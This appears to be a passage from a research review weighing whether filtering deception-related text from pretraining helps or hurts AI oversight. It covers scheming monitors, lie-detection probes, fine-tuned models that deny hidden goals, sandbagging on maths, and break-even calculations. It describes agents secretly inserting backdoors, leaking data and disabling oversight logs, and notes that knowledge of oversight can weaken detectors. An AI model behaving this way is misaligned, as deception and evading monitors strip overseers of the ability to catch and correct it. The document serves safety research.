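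The monitor's task also differs from its training. The chess model practised predicting replies and was tested on the same skill. A monitor trained on a swindler's letters would practise predicting what a swindler writes next, not recognising that a swindler wrote the letter. Investigations and exposés would be closer to its job, so a developer might do better to add those back first.

Filtering may leave more relevant text for deception than for most skills, because people conceal and mislead in so many kinds of writing that even a thorough filter would miss a lot. By Marosi and Antal's account, that should make the skill easier to restore. The remaining text would help least with misconduct specific to AI systems, such as disabling a log of their own actions, because ordinary text contains few examples of it.

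### Fine-tuning on labelled examples

Training on labelled examples teaches the monitor its task directly. Storf and colleagues trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on their 2,000 synthetic transcripts, half of which showed scheming. They taught it to answer 10 for a scheming transcript and 1 for an honest one. They then tested it on about 6,700 transcripts from more realistic settings and compared its results with those from the best of 15 prompts.

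Their measure, partial AUROC, is the average share of scheming that the monitor catches at false-positive rates up to 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.1. Choosing the best prompt raised the score by 0.19, to about 0.91, and fine-tuning did no better, at 0.907. The table breaks the results down by setting, with an example of the agent's secret task in each.

| Example of the secret task | Before tuning | Best prompt | Fine-tuned |
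|---|---|---|---|
| Download and run a malicious script | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Insert an administrator backdoor | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.943 |
| Leak bank account details | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Forward sensitive emails | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.826 |
| Disable oversight logging | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.737 |

The monitor needed little help to recognise a malicious script, which looks harmful whoever runs it. Prompts and fine-tuning helped it much more with detecting leaked details, forwarded emails and disabled logs, though it remained weakest on disabled logs after tuning. The email results exclude transcripts that were too long for the test, which were probably harder.

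Since the labelled transcripts and the best prompt gave nearly the same result, both may mainly have shown Kimi K2.6 how to use knowledge it already had. A filtered model would have less of that knowledge, so it would have to learn more from the transcripts. They might help it more than they helped Kimi K2.6, because it would have more to learn, or less, because 2,000 transcripts can't replace everything a model reads about deception in pretraining. In the toxicity experiments, models with filtered pretraining still did worse than unfiltered ones after fine-tuning on far more examples.

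Training harder on the same transcripts made the monitor worse. At the highest learning rate, the model fitted the training labels closely but soon gave about 87% of the held-out transcripts a score of 1 or 10. That leaves a developer almost no intermediate scores for setting a threshold with few false alarms.

Storf and colleagues tested only simple methods on one model and haven't tried others, such as reinforcement learning. They consider their result a lower bound on what fine-tuning can do. *Telling FIBS* lists monitors that use reasoning, as in *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* (2026), among the leading approaches. No published monitor of this kind appears to start from a deception-filtered base model. Commercial services' content screening rejected Storf and colleagues' transcripts about scheming, so outside researchers would also have trouble using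 those services to train one.

Labelled examples work best when they resemble the deception the monitor will meet. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured this with probes on Gemma 2 9B. To train each probe, they gave the model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. They left out the last few words of each statement so that the probe would learn from the model's intention rather than the statement's truth.

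The researchers wrote 57 pairs of instructions, some for particular kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. In the scores below, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Probe | Average score over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
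| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

The third figure is too high, because choosing the best probes after seeing their scores also rewards luck. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself scored far higher, reaching at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. On lies that models told under pressure, the generic probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while a probe trained with instructions about pressure scored 0.697. So a developer who knows what kind of deception to expect can prepare for it fairly well. A filtered monitor would depend more on such preparation, because it would have less general knowledge to apply to cases its developers didn't foresee.

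### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

A prompt is the easiest remedy, since it needs no training and a developer can change it in minutes. EleutherAI found that filtered models can use knowledge supplied in a prompt, so a filtered monitor should be able to follow a description of deceptive tactics. No one has measured how much of the gap between filtered and unfiltered monitors such a description would close.

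Storf and colleagues' simplest prompt asked only for a suspicion score from 1 to 10. One of their best prompts defined scheming as pursuing hidden goals or evading oversight. It listed signs such as misleading an auditor, applying rules unevenly for strategic benefit and making a system hard to replace, and told the monitor to look for a consistent pattern across several decisions. Someone who had read little about deception could follow most of this, although recognising "strategic benefit" takes some idea of what goals an AI might have.

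The researchers also found that an instruction written to correct one type of mistake often led the monitor to make others. For example, telling a monitor to be more suspicious of deleted files tends to make it more suspicious of every transcript, including honest ones. They stopped after three rounds of corrections because further changes were doing harm. These side effects could be a larger problem for a developer trying to make up for a filtered corpus, who would need to explain many more things.

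The monitor also has to read the prompt with every transcript. The median transcript from one of Storf and colleagues' generators was about 4,500 tokens long, so a 4,500-token handbook would roughly double the reading for a typical transcript. Developers could reduce the computation by storing and reusing the model's processing of the handbook, or by showing only the parts relevant to each case. But choosing the relevant parts requires some suspicion of what the agent is doing, which a filtered monitor may lack.

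### Reading the policy model's activations

A probe can avoid some of these problems because it uses what the policy model itself represents, so it doesn't need a monitor that understands deception. *Telling FIBS* describes a dataset of 163,016 transcripts for training such probes. About half contain a statement that the model believes to be false. In most of those, the statement contradicts something earlier in the transcript, so the researchers could label it without guessing what a particular model believed.

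To check an agent, the researchers add a question after each of its actions, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for. They fill in the answer "Yes", then "No", and compare the probe's readings. If the agent has just done something unauthorised, "No" would be a lie and should score as more deceptive. The probes read six layers of the model, and the more elaborate ones combine information across layers and words.

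The strongest probes scored 98.7% and 98.0% on two collections of agent tasks with hidden sabotage, where guessing would score 50%. The strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions scored 97.7% and 97.6%. At a false-positive rate of 1% on Qwen3.5-397B, however, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor using Kimi K3. The researchers set every detector's threshold on the same transcripts they tested it on, so the detectors would probably miss more sabotage in use. They also warn that false positives may be a challenge for real deployments.

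More varied training data helped the probes, which kept improving as the researchers increased the number of training examples from about 3,000 to 153,000, with no sign of levelling off. This is more encouraging than the results from Natarajan and colleagues, whose probes each learned from one pair of instructions. A large enough collection of deceptions may cover much of the variety that a single narrow probe misses.

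### When training makes the model lie

Probes face a harder test when a model lies because of its training and nothing in the transcript contradicts the lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fine-tuned models to have seven kinds of hidden behaviour and to deny them when asked. In one kind, the model acts on a belief that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms for the speaker when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but says it has no information when asked directly whether the user is male or female.

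The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. The table compares their detectors' performance on these lies and on lies the model was prompted to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. AUROC measures how well the scores separate lies from honest answers across all thresholds. Guessing gives 0.5 on both, and all figures are medians.

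| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC did not. Its scores still partly separated the lies from the honest answers, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary text no longer suited those scores. This failure would matter in practice because a monitor needs a threshold. A separate model that read the policy model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the lie.

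*Telling FIBS* tested its probes on seven of the same models and one new one, with much better results. Its main probe had a median AUROC of 90.8% across the eight. The newer probes were trained on more varied examples and had a more elaborate design, and the researchers selected the test answers somewhat differently, so it isn't clear which change helped most. The main probe also did no better than the simpler method of asking each model whether it had been truthful and measuring how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" or "No", which had a median of 91.3%.

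The probe did worst, scoring 63%, on a model trained to do badly at maths questions in English. The researchers suspect this model didn't believe it had such a goal when they asked about it. When they showed it an example of its own behaviour before asking, the probe's score rose to 93%. Cooney and colleagues had found that models of this kind reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths problems. Both findings could be right if the model keeps track of the goal while it does maths but not while it answers questions about itself.

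The new model steered business customers towards a fictional company's computers and denied doing so, but behaved normally with users of a free service. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%. But a probe can detect only what the model believes at that moment, so with free users it flagged only 2% of the same denials, even though the model still had the hidden goal.

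### What filtering the policy model could do to a probe

Filtering the policy model's corpus might also weaken probes, because a probe works only if the model represents deception distinctly. The probes in *Telling FIBS* scored far lower on the smallest model of each family. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and found that all their detectors caught prompted lies better in more capable models. Small models differ from filtered ones in many ways, but these results show that detection depends on what the policy model has learned as well as on the probe.

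Li and colleagues' account of toxicity suggests that filtering could make a model's representation of deception overlap more with other concepts. A probe might then respond whenever lying came up, and fail to distinguish an agent that lies to its user from one that summarises a novel about a liar. Rathi and Radford's filtered models had similar trouble telling medical subjects apart.

However, a probe may not need such fine distinctions. The training examples in *Telling FIBS* mostly contain claims that contradict the record, and probes trained on them also detected many lies about hidden goals. A deception filter would keep most of the text that teaches a model about contradictions. A policy model that deliberately misleads its user has to keep track of the truth in some form. Filtering might therefore do little damage to a probe for false statements but more to a probe for harmful intentions.

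A policy model may also make false statements without representing them as false. Cooney and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can teach a model to give a false answer as a reflex. A filtered model rewarded for saying "all tests passed" might learn to say it reflexively, and a probe for lying would then have nothing to detect. A monitor that compared the report with the test log could still catch the error, whether or not the model represented the report as false. This is a good reason to keep a monitor that reads the transcript even if the probes work well.

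Researchers could measure the damage without pretraining new models by using the ones Tice and colleagues released, which were pretrained with and without AI discourse. They could train the same probes on both versions with the public dataset from *Telling FIBS*, then compare the probes' miss rates on contradictions and on denials of a hidden goal. They would first have to fine-tune both versions to hold the same hidden goal and check that each had learned it. Otherwise, the probes might score lower on the filtered model only because it had no goal to hide.

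## How much safer is a model trained on filtered text?

In the main experiment on filtering out text about AI, a model trained without that text chose misaligned actions 31–45% less often, but the difference shrank after post-training. The experiment tested answers to written questions, and nobody appears to have measured whether a filtered model deceives less, or less well, in actual work. Filtering out text on biology, weapons and medicine did reduce models' knowledge of those subjects, but a little training on the missing text often restored it. Deception may also be harder to filter out than a scientific subject, because a model could learn to deceive from rewards, without any text about deception.

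### What the filtered model had not read

Tice and colleagues tested self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea that a language model might learn to misbehave from text about AI that misbehaves. A model playing an AI assistant has to predict what such an assistant would do, and much of what people write about AI describes machines that lie, seize power or resist being shut down.

The group trained four main versions of its model. It trained the first on an ordinary corpus and the second on the same corpus with AI discourse removed. For the third and fourth, it added synthetic documents to the ordinary corpus, equal to about 1% of it, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems behaved well in the third version's documents and badly in the fourth's.

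The blocklists removed any document containing one of 221 terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language model". They also removed documents that paired a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with one of 336 other terms, such as "kills" or "deceives". The researchers aimed to catch all 230 documents about misaligned machines in a hand-labelled sample while removing less than 10% of the corpus. Lists this broad also catch harmless text. One included "LLM", which is also the name of a law degree. But stories about people lying to each other stayed in unless they mentioned AI, so the experiment can't show what removing text about human deception would do.

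Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test questions from essays, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor share the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals while it appears to evaluators to share the developers' goals. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503, from the textbook, had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations. The researchers asked every question in eight ways, half of them with the answers in reverse order.

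The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, where random guessing would give 50%. For the figures after post-training, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| What the model read | Before post-training, main questions | Before, textbook questions | After post-training, main questions | After, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
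| Corpus without AI discourse | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Ordinary corpus plus well-behaved AI | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Filtered corpus plus well-behaved AI | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Ordinary corpus plus misbehaving AI | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |

Filtering clearly helped before post-training, but adding documents about well-behaved AI helped far more and didn't require removing anything. With those documents in the corpus, filtering made little further difference. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training also worked, lowering misaligned choices to about 1% before post-training and 9% after it.

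Many of these documents describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and decides against it, so a filter that removed text about misbehaviour would remove them. Maini and colleagues' explanations of harmful text had a similar effect on harmful requests.

The filtered model may have chosen better partly because it had no strong expectations about AI systems. Tice and colleagues also gave the models a personality test and asked them to answer as an AI. Before post-training, the filtered model's answers were closer to random guesses than the unfiltered model's, and it scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a trait that includes a readiness to manipulate people. The researchers suspect that it had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. If so, filtering removed bad examples of AI behavior but did not add good ones.

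### What remained after post-training

All the models then had the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then with preference training. On the main questions, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from 14 percentage points to 6. The gap was 4 points with no description of the assistant in the prompt and 10 points with "You are an AI assistant."

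Post-training at a frontier lab might change these figures substantially. The safety examples used here mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous content, and had little to do with deception or power-seeking. Tice and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now use heavily. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model.

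Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI made the most misaligned choices before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer than either the filtered or the unfiltered model. Drawing on Li and colleagues' work on toxicity, Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to train away if the model has learned it well. If that is right, removing text about misaligned AI could make post-training less effective.

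But two results give reason to doubt this. When the researchers added the same kind of text only near the end of pretraining, the models still made misaligned choices in 42–43% of cases after post-training. The model trained on that text throughout had also started to improve before post-training, while it was still being trained on text about misbehaving AI, and the researchers can't explain why.

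The result could also be an accident of one training run. Each run cost roughly $35,000 by the researchers' estimate, so they trained each version only once. Their error margins of about one or two percentage points show how much the answers varied with the wording of the prompt, not how much the results would vary if someone trained the same model again.

### Stated choices and actual behaviour

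All these percentages describe stated choices. The questions put an honest option beside a dishonest one, whereas an agent at work would have to notice the opportunity to deceive, think of something false to say, and keep its story consistent with whatever else the user might see. Tice and colleagues say their figures reflect "propensities rather than execution". The overall percentages also combine deception with other topics such as flattery and power-seeking, so the effect on deception alone could be larger or smaller.

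In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which fine-tuning data would make a model misaligned. As part of this, they removed suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, and fine-tuned models on the rest. In most cases, these models chose misaligned answers less often on multiple-choice questions than models fine-tuned on the whole collection. But the models fine-tuned on filtered data showed little advantage in an audit of open-ended conversations.

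This experiment filtered fine-tuning data, and the audit may have been too insensitive to detect a real improvement. The result is still a reason not to interpret the fall from 45% to 31% as a fall in deception. To measure deception, a developer would need to put filtered and unfiltered models in situations where deceiving would benefit them, and count how often each model deceived.

### How much capability a filter removes

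A filtered model might also deceive less skilfully. Nobody has tested this directly, but several groups have measured how much knowledge a filter removes.

In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's strictest filter removed 8–9% of documents. The researchers tested the models' biology knowledge with four-option questions, but always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, the model rated each answer separately without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that version, and their scores on general tests did not drop noticeably.

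Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues tested models on four-option questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. To compare the two, the researchers subtracted the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67.

The filter therefore cut the model's above-chance score on the knowledge test by about a third, the 33% reduction the researchers report, without a significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. The drop was only 2.9 points because the unfiltered model scored little better than chance.

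Rathi and Radford used a different measure for medicine. They took the error that a filtered model made in predicting medical text, and worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error. The slowdown is

computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same error.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

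The larger figure is uncertain because it seems to rely on extending the trend beyond Rathi and Radford's data. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. An unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation would have only about 20 million parameters, but the smallest model they report had 61 million. The figure is also based on error in predicting text, which is an indirect measure of practical skill, although the filtered models did badly on medical exams too.

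The slowdown grew with model size, because unfiltered models improved faster than filtered ones. If the same held for deception, filtering would matter most for the most capable policy models. But Rathi and Radford warn that a large enough model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

They also found that filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they flipped labels at random to imitate a worse classifier, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Removing more text made up for some of this but also made the models worse at everything else. Deception is harder to label than medicine, so a figure like 7,000 is probably far too high for filtering deception.

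### Supplying the missing knowledge

A filtered policy model, like a filtered monitor, can use knowledge in its prompt. To measure this, EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers on the filtered subject. An expert would know the answers, and anyone else could find them in the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

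AI agents often have a web browser and read files and messages from other agents. An agent that found a deceptive tactic described in one of these sources could presumably follow it. Rathi and Radford point out that filtering would still have one advantage, because a model working on an unfamiliar subject would have to write out more of its reasoning, which gives a monitor more to read. A filtered policy model might have to plan a deception step by step, where an unfiltered one could deceive with little written planning. This would help only if the monitor could see the reasoning and understand its purpose.

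EleutherAI also tried circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. This stopped filtered models from using the answers in the abstracts, but fine-tuning the models and then showing them the abstract defeated every defence EleutherAI tried. A developer who used circuit breaking against deception would have to avoid applying it to the monitor, which might otherwise be unable to use a prompt explaining what deception looks like.

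### How easily the effect wears off

EleutherAI filtered biology text out of a model's pretraining data, and fine-tuning the model on 300 million tokens of the missing text didn't undo the filter's effect. Earlier defences, which researchers added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. More recent work suggests that filtering is less durable than EleutherAI's result implied.

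In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training text of models with up to about a billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

To make the effect last longer, they also trained the models to be bad at predicting medical text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

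ordinary: θ ← θ − η∇L(kept text)
suppression: θ ← θ + cη∇L(removed text),

where *θ* stands for the model's weights, *L* for its prediction error, *η* for the size of a step and *c* for the strength of the suppression, which was between 3 and 5 in the main experiments. The first step reduces the error and the second increases it. The table gives the number of tokens, in millions, that each model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. Unlearning here means a standard method that disrupts a filtered model's handling of medical text after pretraining.

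| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made the model need 20 times as much text to regain what it had lost as filtering alone did. The model lost little general ability, but it became somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep. For deception, the nearest subjects might be error, persuasion and fiction. A monitor built on the same model would presumably also be harder to repair, since it would need far more text to relearn the missing material.

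The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why one filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens while another was still behind after 300 million. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, and a model can probably improve at that quickly by picking up their vocabulary and style. EleutherAI tested specific facts, which a model has to learn one by one. Everyday deception of a user seems to require few specialised facts, so the smaller figure may be the better guide for deception. The skills that Marosi and Antal withheld also came back with little training.

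The same pattern holds outside ordinary language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from text. In one test, they compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory results. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 either way.

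Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost about $47 to $79 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing EleutherAI's filter would cost less than $100 if someone already had suitable text. EleutherAI had argued that such text could be the main obstacle, since the hazardous science questions and documents behind its own tests cost over $200,000 to produce, but text about deception is much easier to find.

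These experiments imitate an attacker who deliberately trains the knowledge back in. A company that keeps its model's weights private has less to fear from outsiders, but its own later training could undo the filter by accident. Fine-tuning EleutherAI's filtered models on Wikipedia articles taught them no more of the missing biology. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models further on Python programs and multiple-choice questions, which hardly changed how often the models made misaligned choices. So later training on unrelated subjects seems fairly safe. Post-training data for an assistant or agent is less clearly unrelated to deception, because it often includes sales conversations, negotiations and reports on the agent's own work.

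### Is deception a body of knowledge?

EleutherAI's researchers asked why filtering worked well for biology when it had worked poorly for harmful behaviour. The toxicity experiments had suggested that models sometimes need to read harmful text to learn not to produce it. The researchers tested filtered models from Maini and colleagues and found that they didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning any better than unfiltered ones.

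The researchers suggest that the experiments' results differ because filters remove knowledge more easily than propensities. Knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of it. A propensity, such as a tendency to write insults or to go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise information, so a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. This is speculation, and the experiments also differ in their models, filters and tests.

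Deception does seem to depend partly on precise knowledge. A policy model that wanted to avoid detection would benefit from knowing which tests developers use, what their logs record and whether a monitor reads its reasoning. Much of this information appears in a limited number of technical documents, which a filter could find fairly easily. *Out of Context Obfuscation*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports that knowledge about oversight can lower a detector's success under some conditions. Tice and colleagues generally prefer adding good examples over filtering, but they think filtering may still be worthwhile for detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

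The most common deceptions in everyday use require much less knowledge than elaborate schemes against oversight. Falsely telling a user that a backup ran requires knowing what a finished backup report looks like and that the user would like one. Writing an honest report requires the same knowledge, so a filter that removed it would make the model useless as an assistant. A model that keeps this knowledge can still lie about its work. We therefore expect filtering to weaken elaborate schemes more than plain false claims.

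### Learning to deceive from rewards

Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to deceive, even if it was never trained on text about deception. Suppose a coding agent that fails at a task can either admit it or claim success. If false claims of success are often rewarded, training will make them more common. The agent only has to make such a claim occasionally, by chance, for training to reinforce it.

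A simple calculation shows how filtering would affect this. Let *p* be the chance that the agent falsely claims success after a failure, and let *Δ* be the extra reward it gets on average for doing so. If training adjusts a single number that determines *p*, and always moves it in the direction that raises the average reward, then

rate of change of p ∝ p²(1 − p)²Δ.

When *p* starts small, the time for false claims to become the usual response is roughly proportional to 1/(pΔ). Lowering *p* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would make this take about a hundred times as long, perhaps longer than the training lasts. But filtering lowered misaligned choices on the main questions by 31%, and the same reduction in *p* would make it take only about 45% longer.

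Real training adjusts billions of numbers and is much noisier, so these figures are only illustrative. The calculation does show that filtering can lower *p*, but *Δ* depends on how often the reward system catches false claims. If the reward system relies on a monitor that filtering has made less accurate, *Δ* will rise.

No one appears to have published an experiment in which a deception-filtered model was trained with rewards and monitored for deception. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning on examples. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining corpora gave consistent protection. After fine-tuning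 on the bad medical advice, for instance, the filtered model generated the claim that society should strictly enforce gender roles.

The experiment shows that a small amount of flawed training can cancel the benefit of filtering a whole corpus. It doesn't show that rewards would teach a filtered model to lie, because these models learned from written examples, and answers like the one above are extreme but not deceptive. Tice and colleagues cite research by MacDiarmid and others in which emergent misalignment also appeared in realistic post-training.

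Developers may also have trouble spotting the flawed data in advance. *Alignment Forecasting* tested whether frontier models could predict, from samples of fine-tuning data, whether training on that data would make another model misaligned. On a balanced set of cases, where guessing would give 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. A more elaborate method, in which one model investigated the data and a statistical formula combined its findings with other information, reached 69.7%. Even with that method, a developer who had carefully filtered the pretraining corpus could later fine-tune the model on harmful examples that looked harmless.

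## When does the gain from a weaker deceiver outweigh the loss in the monitor?

Filtering both models reduces undetected deception only if the policy model's successful attempts fall by a larger factor than the monitor's misses rise. On the best available figures, the benefit would disappear if filtering raised a monitor's miss rate from 20% to about 29%. That margin would be smaller if the policy model later relearned to deceive, or if both models had the same gaps in knowledge.

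### The break-even calculation

Let *a* be the rate at which the policy model attempts to deceive, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds if the monitor doesn't flag it, and *m* the monitor's miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Then

undetected harm = a × s × m.

If *a′*, *s′* and *m′* are the values after filtering, the developer gains as long as

m′ < m × (a / a′) × (s / s′).

Nobody has measured these quantities for a deception-filtered model, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Tice and colleagues found that filtering reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Suppose that real attempts fall in the same ratio and that unflagged attempts succeed as often as before. A miss rate of 20% could then rise to 20 × 45/31, or about 29%, before the loss in the monitor outweighed the gain from a weaker deceiver. On the textbook questions, where misaligned choices fell from 40% to 22%,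 the limit would be about 36%. With the smaller gap that remained on the main questions after post-training, it would be only about 24%.

A monitor's miss rate can grow by the same proportion whatever its starting value before it cancels the gain, so a good monitor's miss rate can rise by the fewest percentage points. With the first ratio, a miss rate of 2% could rise only to 2.9%, while a monitor that already misses 69% of attempts could miss all of them without cancelling the gain.

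A rise in the miss rate from 20% to 29% could also be hard to notice in an overall accuracy score. If the monitor's suspicion scores for honest and deceptive cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer allows a 1% false-positive rate, those miss rates correspond to scores of 98.7 and 97.9 out of 100 on the scale that Longpre and colleagues used for toxicity. Their milder filters lowered toxicity recognition by 0.7–1.8%, though from a lower starting point.

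Toxicity is the only subject where experiments have measured something like both the gain and the loss. The strictest filter on C4 cut toxic output by 52%. On the hardest test, the detector's miss rate, estimated from the same bell curves, rose from about 82% to 91%. Multiplied together, these changes would reduce undetected toxic text by about 47%. If the miss rate had started at 20% and the two curves had moved closer together by the same amount, it would have risen to about 34%, and undetected toxic text would still have fallen by 18%.

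But those models had no safety training. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model pretrained only on clean text was more toxic after preference training than the one that had also read toxic text. If the same is true of deception, filtering increases both the number of attempts to deceive and the share that the monitor misses, so there is no gain to outweigh the loss.

Later training could also erase the gain. Suppose filtering lowers attempts from 45 to 31 and raises the miss rate from 20% to 25%, which leaves undetected harm 14% lower. If rewards in later training push attempts back up to 36, just over a third of the way to 45, undetected harm returns to its level without filtering. If attempts return to 45, it is 25% higher than without filtering. This seems a realistic danger because a developer keeps training the policy model to do its work better but may leave the monitor unchanged.

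### The four pairings

Suppose an unfiltered policy model attempts a deception in 4,500 of every million tasks and a filtered one in 3,100. The unfiltered monitor misses 20% of attempts, the filtered monitor misses 30%, and half of the unflagged attempts succeed. The table gives the number of undetected successes per million tasks in three cases: filtering lowers only the number of attempts, filtering also lowers the success rate to 40%, and the policy model later relearns everything that filtering removed.

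| Policy model | Monitor | Fewer attempts | Fewer and less successful attempts | Policy model relearns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Unfiltered | Filtered | 675 | 675 | 675 |
| Filtered | Unfiltered | 310 | 248 | 450 |
| Filtered | Filtered | 465 | 372 | 675 |

With these numbers, filtering both models does slightly more harm than filtering neither if the filtered policy model deceives less often but just as skillfully, and 17% less harm if it also deceives less skillfully. The result therefore depends heavily on how filtering affects skill, which nobody has tested. Pairing a filtered policy model with an unfiltered monitor does the least harm in the first two cases and no more than the baseline in the third.

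### A cruder deceiver may be easier to catch

The table gives each monitor a single miss rate, whichever model is trying to deceive it. The miss rate actually depends on both models, and a clumsy deceiver should be easier to catch. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game and gives each model two Elo ratings, one for overseeing and one for getting past an overseer. It uses the same formula as the Among Us ratings, so the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the overseer's rating and its opponent's.

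An overseer rated 100 points above its opponent wins about 64% of the time. If filtering lowers both models' ratings by 150 points, the overseer still wins 64%. If the policy model loses 150 points and the monitor only 50, the overseer wins 76%. If the monitor loses 150 and the policy model 50, it wins 50%. On this account, if both filtered models lost the same amount of skill, the miss rate would stay roughly the same. The bottom row of the table would then start at 310 instead of 465, and the developer would get the full benefit of fewer attempts.

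The losses may not be equal, though. Engels and colleagues also had models play Mafia, with five villagers against one mafia player. Ratings in both roles rose roughly in line with general ability, but faster for villagers. In that game, a filter that lowered both models' general ability by the same amount would therefore harm detection more than deception. The effect is probably small, since removing AI discourse lowered general test scores by only about one point. It may also be specific to Mafia, or to this version of it, because Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger models improved mainly as deceivers in Among Us.

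The formula also treats every deception as equally harmful. A filter that halved the number of elaborate schemes but didn't reduce false claims of finished work would barely change *a*, but might remove much of the serious harm.

### Two models with the same gap

Models that learned from the same filtered corpus may fail on the same cases, and an average miss rate hides this. Suppose a filtered monitor misses 10% of familiar deceptions and 50% of unfamiliar ones. Its developer tests it on equal numbers of each and finds a miss rate of 30%. But the policy model hasn't read about the familiar tricks either, so the deceptions it learns from rewards may be mostly unfamiliar. If nine in ten are, the miss rate in use is

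0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 46%.

With 3,100 attempts and a success rate of 50%, 713 deceptions would go undetected, which is more than any figure in the table.

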